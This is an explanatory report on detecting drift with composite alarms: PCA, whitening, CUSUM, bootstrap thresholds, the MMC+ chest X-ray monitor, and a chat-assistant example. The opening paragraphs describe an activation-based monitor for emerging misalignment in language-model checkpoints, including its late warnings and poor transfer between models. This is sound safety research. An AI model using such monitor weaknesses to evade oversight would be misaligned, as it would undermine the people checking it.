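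The first component sometimes did better than all seven traits. In cross-validation on only the calibration data, a logistic classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and safe checkpoints) of 82.3% with the first component and 76.9% with all seven traits. The researchers also trained the models for much longer on harmless general instructions. A classifier that used the seven traits and the number of training steps wrongly flagged 95% of Llama's checkpoints, while one that used the first component and the number of steps flagged none. With the first component alone, the alarm went off at about 69% of the harmless checkpoints across the four models.

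The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous test runs, it raised the alarm before misalignment crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It also transferred unevenly between models. With random forests calibrated on the smaller models, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16%. The operator of a rented chat assistant could not use the method, because it needs access to the model's activations.

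### Tracing an alarm back to the descriptors

An operator who uses components or distances can try to identify the signals behind an alarm after it goes off. Ojha (2025), in *Hierarchical Robust PCA for Scalable Data Quality Monitoring in Multi-level Aggregation Pipelines*, proposes finding the component with an unusual score and then the feature with the largest weight in it. This would not help with the assistant's first component, because all three length signals have the same weight. The operator would have to multiply each signal's weight by its reading for the week to see which one had moved. Ojha's tests used synthetic data and measured whether the method flagged corrupted records, not whether it identified the right features.

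Engineers who monitor industrial processes often examine the residual, the part of the readings that the main components cannot reproduce. Suppose the operator keeps the assistant's first three components, and length and list items both rise by 3 while reading difficulty stays at 0. The first component can only represent the three length signals moving together, so it reproduces them as 2, 2 and 2. This leaves residuals of 1, 1 and −2. Reading difficulty, the only one of the three that did not move, accounts for two-thirds of the sum of squared residuals.

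This effect is called smearing. The calculation is correct, since reading difficulty is out of line with the other two signals, but a dashboard that named it as the main cause would mislead investigators.

The Mason-Young-Tracy decomposition gives a more readable answer. It splits D² into the squared z-score of one signal on its own, then the squared z-score of a second signal given the first, then a third given both, and so on. For the week in which length was at 1.2 and list items at −1.2, the steps are:

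1. Reply length on its own contributes 1.2² = 1.44, which is unremarkable.
2. With a correlation of 0.8, replies this long should have list items at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The actual reading is 2.16 lower. The standard deviation of list items for a given reply length is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the z-score is −3.6 and the contribution is 12.96.
3. Reading difficulty is where the other two signals predict it should be, and refusals and hedging are at their baselines, so they contribute nothing.

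The contributions add up to 14.4. In the original units, the second step means that replies averaging 232 words normally have about 3.2 list items, but this week they had 2.7. Anyone can check this against the transcripts.

However, the split depends on the order in which the descriptors are added. If the operator starts with reading difficulty and then adds length, length contributes 4.0 instead of 1.44 and list items contribute 10.4 instead of 12.96. Five signals have 120 possible orders and 80 distinct terms, and twenty signals have more than ten million terms. A practical shortcut is to report each descriptor's ordinary z-score alongside its z-score given all the others. If only list items rise, to a z-score of 3, the two scores are 3.0 and 5.6 for list items, and 0 and −2.5 for length and difficulty each. The −2.5 still shows some smearing, but the 0 shows that neither length nor difficulty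 has moved.

### Whitening that keeps the names

The operator can also try to preserve the names before combining the signals. Many different transformations produce uncorrelated signals with equal variance, because rotating a whitened set leaves it white. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer compared several in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (2018). To keep the new variables as similar as possible to the originals, they recommend multiplying the standardised signals by the inverse square root of their correlation matrix:

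y = Σ^(−1/2) z

For the assistant, this leaves refusals and hedging unchanged. The new length signal is 1.70 times reply length, minus 0.54 times list items, minus 0.54 times difficulty, and the other two follow the same pattern. Each of these three new signals has a correlation of 0.84 with its original, so a team could keep the labels, perhaps with a note that "length" means length relative to the other two signals.

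In the week when all five signals were at 1.2, each whitened length signal was 0.74. Adding the five whitened signals gives a standardised composite of 2.07, with a p-value of about 0.02. That is better than the 1.92 from the plain sum and close to the 2.13 from one vote per family. The sum of their squares is exactly D², so the operator can run both alarms on the same five named signals.

The whitened signals' names become less accurate as the overlap between the original signals grows. If the length signals correlated at 0.95 instead of 0.8, each whitened signal would have a correlation of only 0.72 with its original. Whitening also spreads a change in one signal across the others. If only list items rise, to 3, the whitened readings are 5.1 for list items and −1.6 for each of the other two length signals. The method relies on an estimated covariance matrix, so it has the same problem as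 the distance when the baseline is short.

### The price of named composites

Giving each named family one vote avoids most of these difficulties. Principal components explain as much variance as possible for their number, so comparing the families with the same number of components shows how much explained variance is lost by using named families.

For the assistant, using family averages instead of principal components loses no explained variance. The length family's average is the first component on a different scale, and the three families together explain 92% of the variance, the same as the first three components. The loss is small even when the correlations within the family are unequal. If the three correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 instead of all being 0.8, the simple average would still capture 99.9% of the variance that the best component captures.

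But explained variance is a poor guide to an alarm's usefulness. The next table shows how much of the five signals' variance each composite explains, and its power at a 1% false-alarm rate when every descriptor shifts by 1.2.

| Composite | Variance explained | Power |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 52% | 15% |
| Plain sum | 45% | 34% |
| One vote per family | 31% | 42% |

The composite that best describes normal variation is the worst at detecting this drift, because it leaves out two of the descriptors that moved.

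In *One Table, Many Queries*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) faced the choice between named metrics and principal components on a larger scale. Their benchmark evaluates how well models of tabular data generate artificial records, fill in missing values, and predict a target category or number. They audited the benchmark's metrics for redundancy before combining them.

| Task | Metrics | Clusters of similar metrics | Principal components | Variance explained | Named axes kept |
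|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating records | 29 | 17 | 5 | 80% | 7 |
| Filling in values | 10 | 8 | 3 | 74% | 6 |
| Predicting categories | 10 | 4 | 2 | 88% | 4 |
| Predicting numbers | 5 | 2 | 1 | 86% | 3 |

PCA reduced the 54 metrics to 11 components, but the researchers chose 20 named axes instead, which gave them nearly twice as many scores to report. These counts don't show how accurate or sensitive an alarm using either version would be.

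The researchers accepted the longer list because two metrics can lie along the same component without being interchangeable. They merged metrics only if they measured the same quantity and pointed in the same direction, and weighted the metrics within each axis equally. For example, they combined accuracy with three similar measures of correct classification, but kept calibration (whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right) separate.

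Their later results support this caution. Methods that generated records closely resembling the real data tended to rank lower at predicting categories, while methods whose generated data were useful for training a predictor tended to rank higher. A single score for the quality of generated data would have combined two properties that were related to prediction in opposite ways.

### Whether a name means anything

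Names are useful only if different people understand them the same way. *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) proposes a test for text features. Two annotators receive only the written definition of a feature and apply it independently to the same texts. The feature passes if their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is at least 0.70. If the annotators err independently and at the same rate, passing means that each mislabels at most about 8% of the texts.

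Simple counting rules, such as the assistant's list-item count, pass automatically because anyone who runs the same code gets the same result. Hedging is harder to judge consistently, since one person may read "this may depend on your situation" as evasive and another as accurate. If a principal component is labeled "verbosity", someone has to define that label before anyone can apply it, and the definition may fit the component only loosely.

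The researchers used two language models as annotators for most of the screening, then recruited 232 people to check the results. People found the features that passed clearer than those from a comparable method, and the features predicted about as well. But on one of the ten tasks, the two models agreed with each other more than two people did, with a kappa about 0.36 higher. The models may make the same mistakes, so a team that validates its hedging descriptor with two AI judges should also have people label a sample.

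The paper adds a second requirement, that a feature must not simply restate the outcome it is supposed to explain. A descriptor called "low-quality reply" might correlate well with complaints, and two judges might agree on it, but the operator would learn from an alarm based on it only that the replies had got worse. A rise in refusals or a fall in list items gives investigators something specific to look for in the transcripts.

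## Setting the scale and the threshold on a stable period

The alarm depends on how much each descriptor and the composite normally vary, as measured in the reference window. If that window is short, covers only one season, or contains unusually busy weeks, the false-alarm rate will be wrong whatever weights the operator chooses. If the operator of the chat assistant weights each family equally and scales the composite to have a standard deviation of 1 in stable weeks, the week examined scores 2.13.

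### Test statistics and distances

A test statistic divides a change by its sampling error, so it grows with the sample size, whereas a distance measures the size of the change. Suppose single replies have a standard deviation of 100 words and the operator samples 200 replies a week. The sampling error of the weekly average is then 100 / √200 = 7.1 words. The weekly averages have a larger standard deviation, 10 words, because users' questions also vary from week to week. The table compares three measures of a 2-word rise, which no user would notice.

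| Measure of a 2-word rise | 200 replies a week | 200,000 replies a week |
|---|---|---|
| Test statistic: rise / sampling error | 0.28 | 8.9 |
| Distance: rise / standard deviation of single replies | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| z-score: rise / standard deviation of weekly averages | 0.20 | 0.28 |

With 200,000 replies, the test statistic would set off any alarm, but the z-score barely changes because a larger sample cannot remove the variation that comes from users.

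Small samples, by contrast, can hide real drift. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, artificially raised the share of men in samples of chest X-rays. With 4,000 images, their test detected a 40% increase. With 500 images, its p-value never fell below 0.1.

Distances between whole distributions also depend on sample size, because two samples from the same population never match exactly. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, shows this with the population stability index, which sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of data in each. Singh drew 30 daily batches from an unchanged dataset and used the customary alarm threshold of 0.2. The alarm went off on all 30 days with 50 records per batch, on 12 days with 150, on one or two with 200, and on none with 300. With ten bins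 and a large reference set, the index averages about 9/n for an unchanged batch of n records, which is 0.18 for 50 records, just below the threshold.

For three other detectors, Singh's detailed results show identical counts with and without the Bonferroni correction. This study is therefore not evidence that the correction helped, although Singh also credits it with greatly reducing false alarms from those detectors.

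Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, correct for sample size in MMC+, the successor to the CheXstray monitor. They draw two random samples, U and V, from the reference data, each the same size as the detection window W, and calculate

distance(U, W) − distance(U, V)

The second term is the distance expected by chance between samples of this size, so the difference averages about 0 when nothing has changed. The spread of the results over 20 repetitions shows how uncertain the measurement is.

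### Uneven weeks, missing signals and seasons

A holiday week with fewer replies also changes the scale. In the example above, half of the weekly variance of 100 comes from sampling 200 replies and half from real changes in users' questions. With only 50 replies, the sampling variance grows from 50 to 200, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to √250 = 15.8 words. An average of 232 words then has a z-score of 0.76 instead of 1.2. If the operator kept dividing by 10, the z-score for reply length alone would pass 2.33 in about 7% of stable weeks of this size.

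Kore and colleagues dealt with quiet periods by extending the window until it held 500 images. This keeps the sample size constant but delays the result and mixes older data with new.

If a signal is missing, the operator should recalculate the composite's standard deviation without it. If the hedging classifier fails in the week examined, for example, the recalculated score is 1.76, as in the earlier test without hedging. Entering 0 for hedging without recalculating would give only 1.44, because the missing reading would count as evidence that nothing had changed. Recalculating is safe only if the failure is unrelated to the replies. If the classifier fails on very long replies, the missing reading may be a sign of drift.

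Seasonal change is harder to handle because a reference window from the summer holidays doesn't show what is normal during exams. Comparing exam weeks with last year's exam weeks helps, but last year may have had only four.

Mathieu, von Sachs and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data*, separated faults at observatories that count sunspots from changes in the Sun. They divided each observatory's count by the median across all observatories, then standardised these ratios using a mean and variance that could change over time. A company that runs its assistant in many countries could use the same method to remove a seasonal pattern shared by all of them, but this would also remove the effect of a model update released everywhere at once. A fixed set of test prompts, sent every week, avoids the seasonal pattern and preserves the effect of the update,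 though it cannot detect drift in what users ask.

### Short baselines

The number of extra false alarms from a short baseline varies a lot between baselines. A threshold of 2.33 should give one false alarm every 100 weeks. With 12 reference weeks, the standard error of the baseline mean is 0.29 standard deviations. If the estimated mean is too low by that amount, there is a false alarm every 48 weeks. The estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 21%, and an underestimate of that size would give a false alarm every 30 weeks.

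Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, point out that correcting the average error across operators does not protect an individual operator, who has only one baseline and may use it for years. They propose a threshold that achieves the intended rate with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Their method simulates many baselines from the estimated one and measures how much the required threshold varies.

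If the weekly scores are independent and normally distributed, the 90% guarantee raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 2.7 with 52 reference weeks and about 3.4 with 12. The power to detect a shift of 1.2 in every descriptor falls from 42% to about 29% with 52 weeks and about 18% with 12. A longer baseline therefore improves detection as well as preventing false alarms.

### A threshold from stable data

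The operator can set the threshold without assuming a normal distribution by running the whole alarm on stable data and recording the composite for each week. For a single-week alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the value that 1% of stable weeks exceed. Each week's baseline must come from the other weeks, because a week that helps set its own baseline looks more normal than it should.

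Setting the threshold on a stable period requires a lot of data. With 52 stable weeks, the obvious threshold is the highest composite among them. If the weeks are independent, the true false-alarm rate at that threshold has a 59% chance of exceeding 1%. To be 90% sure that it does not, the operator would need 230 weeks. Gandy and Kvaløy therefore recommend simulating from a fitted distribution when the sample is small and the alarm depends on single extreme readings.

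Resampling is more useful for alarms that combine several weeks. Mathieu and colleagues use a block bootstrap, which the assistant's operator could apply as follows:

1. Collect the stable weeks and keep all five readings from each week together, so that the correlations between signals survive.
2. Divide the record into overlapping blocks of consecutive weeks, such as weeks 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into a long artificial history.
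4. Run the complete alarm on this history with a trial threshold, and record how long it takes to go off.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and adjust the threshold until the average time matches the target.

The blocks matter because one unusual week often follows another. Suppose the composite has a correlation of 0.5 from one week to the next, halving with each further week. The average of four weeks then has a standard deviation 0.72 times that of a single week, compared with 0.5 times if the weeks were independent. A threshold set for 1% false alarms by shuffling weeks individually would give about 5%.

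Longer blocks preserve more of this pattern but leave fewer distinct blocks to draw from. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) increases the block length until the error in the reproduced correlations stops falling noticeably. Blocks of any length will lack seasons and types of harmless event that are missing from the reference window. The operator should also check the threshold on stable weeks not used to set it, much as Kaplan compared repeated samples from unchanged models.

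### Repeated checks and overlapping windows

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but it applies to every check. If the checks are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of p, the average time between false alarms is 1/p checks, and the probability of at least one in T checks is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If each weekly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41%. Reducing that to 5% would require a false alarm rate of 0.1% per week. This would raise the threshold to 3.09 and reduce the power to detect a shift of 1.2 in every descriptor to 17%.

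Checking more often increases the number of false alarms, even if the windows overlap. Suppose the operator checks the past seven days every day instead of once a week. Consecutive windows share six days, so their scores correlate at about 0.86. Each check still has a 1% chance of a false alarm, but there are 365 checks a year instead of 52. The probability of at least one false alarm in the year is roughly 80%, compared with 41% for separate weeks and 97% for 365 independent checks. One strange day stays in the window for a week, so false alarms come in runs, and several alarms in a row are much weaker confirmation than they appear.

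### Gathering evidence over several weeks

An alarm that considers each week separately discards the evidence from a run of moderately high scores. An exponentially weighted moving average keeps some of it:

Eₜ = λCₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁

Here Cₜ is this week's composite and λ is its weight. With λ = 0.2 and independent weeks, the average's standard deviation settles at 1/3. If drift permanently raises the composite by 1, the average rises by 0.67 (two of its standard deviations) after five weeks and eventually by 1 (three standard deviations). Smoothing each signal before taking the weighted sum gives the same result, so the operator can plot the smoothed signals by name and see which ones are rising.

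A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess above an allowance k and never falls below 0:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Cₜ − k)

The alarm goes off when S reaches a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, weekly scores of 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.3 and 1.9 take S to 0.7, 1.0, 2.0, 1.8 and 3.2, so the alarm goes off in the fifth week, although no single score reached 2.33. The week examined, which scored 2.13, would take S from 0 to 1.63, and a second week with the same score would set off the alarm.

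A single false-alarm percentage no longer describes such an alarm well, because each value of S depends on the earlier ones. Statisticians instead use the average run length, the expected number of checks before an alarm. The next table compares this CUSUM with a single-week alarm that has the same average time between false alarms. The CUSUM values were published by SAS, a statistical software company, and the table assumes independent, normally distributed weekly scores.

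| Lasting shift in the composite | Weeks to an alarm, single-week rule | Weeks to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 118 |
| 0.25 | 61 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

A shift of 1 in the composite corresponds to a shift of only 0.56 in each of the assistant's five descriptors. The CUSUM detects this shift in about half the time the other rule takes. The CUSUM has almost no advantage for a composite shift of 2 and is slightly slower for a shift of 3, so an operator who also worries about sudden, large faults could run both rules with stricter thresholds.

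The CUSUM accumulates an error in the baseline just as it accumulates drift. With 16 reference weeks, the baseline mean has a standard error of 0.25. If the estimate is too low by that amount, a stable assistant triggers false alarms every 39 weeks instead of every 118, as in the second row of the table. Gandy and Kvaløy found that this kind of error had a substantial effect on a similar CUSUM even with 1,000 baseline observations.

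*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) constructs running statistics that guarantee a limit on false alarms without assuming a particular distribution. In stable conditions, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop, the statistic's expected value at that point is at most the expected number of checks made. If the alarm goes off when the statistic reaches A, the expected number of checks before a false alarm is therefore at least A. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves for one such design that the probability of a false alarm within m checks is at most m/A. With A = 1,000 and weekly checks, this is at most 5.2% over a year. The operator still has to specify which distributions count as stable, so these guarantees do not protect against an outdated baseline.

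### MMC+ in the pandemic

Merkow and colleagues tested MMC+ on 90,581 chest X-ray studies from 60,062 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, taken between July 2019 and June 2021. They trained a model on the first three months of data to detect nine findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They used October to December 2019 as the reference window and the remaining 18 months as the test period. The detection window covered 30 days and moved forward one day at a time.

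The score has three components with equal weights:

| Component | Data compared | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 17 features, including scanner model, patient age and camera position | 1/3 in total |
| Image appearance | 1,024 numbers from a pretrained medical image model | 1/3 |
| Model output | Predicted probabilities for the nine findings | 1/3 |

For categorical data, Merkow and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which compares the share of data in each category and runs from 0 to 1. For numerical data, they use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Much as in CheXstray, they split the metadata's third of the weight among its features by each feature's correlation with AUROC, here measured in the reference window.

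MMC+ normalises each distance by moving a 30-day window through the reference period and comparing each position with the rest of that period. This gives a mean and standard deviation for each distance, and the MMC+ score is the weighted sum of the resulting z-scores. The baseline is short, because the three-month reference period contains only about three non-overlapping 30-day windows, and it covers only autumn and early winter.

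The reference period contained no known drift, so the researchers had no bad windows to compare with good ones and set the threshold using Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value at least t standard deviations above the mean is at most 1 / (1 + t²). Setting this bound to 1% gives t = √99 ≈ 9.95, which they rounded to 10. The weights add up to 1, so the composite's standard deviation cannot exceed 1 if each component's is 1. The bound therefore holds for any such distribution and any correlations between the signals, provided that the baseline mean and standard deviations are correct.

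This generality makes the threshold very strict, since 2.33 would be enough for a normal distribution. Every descriptor would have to rise by 5.6 standard deviations for the assistant's composite to reach 10. Such a threshold can detect a very large change, but it is much less sensitive to the small, widespread shifts that pooling is useful for detecting.

The pandemic was an upheaval. Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020, and MMC+ rose rapidly from the middle of the month. The researchers counted errors under four assumptions about when the drift began:

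| Assumed onset | Drifted windows missed | Stable windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 27 of 479 | 0 of 234 |
| 17 March | 20 of 472 | 0 of 241 |
| 25 March | 12 of 464 | 0 of 249 |
| 9 April | 0 of 449 | 3 of 264 |

All four rows follow from the score crossing 10 on about 6 April, 27 days after the declaration, and staying above it. The delay is partly due to the 30-day window, which at first contained mostly older images. For the first three onset dates, the best threshold in hindsight was 11.7, which gave exactly the same errors as 10. Any lower threshold that caught the drift earlier must therefore also have flagged some stable windows.

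The absence of false alarms in 234 stable windows is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 69 of the windows end in the test period. The other 165 end in 2019, when the researchers were collecting the training and baseline data. Because consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 days, those 69 contain little more information than two separate months. The threshold worked for this event, but confirming a false-alarm rate of 1% would take years of stable data.

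All three components rose sharply together, so any one of them would probably have revealed the change. The test therefore doesn't show whether combining several weak signals can detect drift that each would miss alone.

After the pandemic's first months had changed what was normal, the researchers replaced the reference window with October to December 2020, and the score returned to its usual range. The score would have returned to that range even if the model had been performing badly throughout, so they recommend an audit before choosing a new baseline.

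### Drift and accuracy

Merkow and colleagues also compared MMC+ with the model's accuracy. They used a language model to extract the correct findings from radiologists' reports, then calculated how often AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference mean.

| Finding | Windows in the normal range, MMC+ below 10 | Windows in the normal range, MMC+ at 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
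| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 91% | 39% |
| Other pleural findings | 98% | 49% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 85% | 81% |
| Support devices | 100% | 84% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 89% |
| Air around the lungs | 100% | 100% |

Performance sometimes left its normal range by improving, as detection of lung opacity did from May 2020. The researchers call a high score a sensitive but not specific indicator of changes in performance. Even the sensitivity is in some doubt, because detection of enlarged hearts was outside its normal range in 29% of the windows with a low score.

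Because the score crossed 10 only once, the last column contains exactly the windows from 6 April 2020 onwards. Splitting the windows at that date would have produced the same table. The figures therefore show that accuracy changed during the pandemic, but not that it follows MMC+ from month to month.

The metadata explained one of the changes better than the composite did. From about June 2020, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger in these images, and detection of enlarged hearts declined at the same time. Yet camera position had the lowest weight of all 17 features, 0.0008, because it was barely associated with accuracy in the reference window. A rise from 20% to 40% is about 35 standard deviations on its own scale, but it adds only about 0.03 to the composite. This is a practical reason to keep the individual signals visible,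 since weights learned from a stable period can be too low for features that matter later.

Kore and colleagues studied the same pandemic at a hospital group in Ontario, using 239,235 chest X-rays. Their detector, which used both the images and the model's outputs, detected the first wave with some delay, while AUROC averaged over 14 findings remained fairly stable. Accuracy on individual findings was more sensitive to drift than the average. The detector's sensitivity depended on what changed. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached about 30%.

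Accuracy can also fall without a reliable drift signal. In simulations from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor of 22 input features raised occasional alerts, but these also appeared before the drift and did not follow its size. A monitor based on principal components raised none. Solozobov's composite also missed changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Only two of the sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues monitor such changes.

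Some methods look for harmful drift more directly. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) monitor disagreement between predictive models in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, and report few false alarms when the data shift without making the model worse. But as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out, disagreement does not reveal deterioration that affects all the models in the same way. The operator therefore still needs some human-checked answers.

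A drift alarm can help the assistant's operator decide when to collect those answers and which ones to check. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a fixed mix of male and female patients while the real mix changes. The operator could have the same problem. Suppose reviewers check 90 everyday conversations and 10 medical ones each month, and find errors in 5% of the everyday ones and 20% of the medical ones. If the sample matches actual use, the overall error rate is 6.5%. If medical questions grow to 90% of use, the true rate becomes 18.5%, but the reviewers will keep reporting 6.5% until somebody notices the drift and changes the sample.
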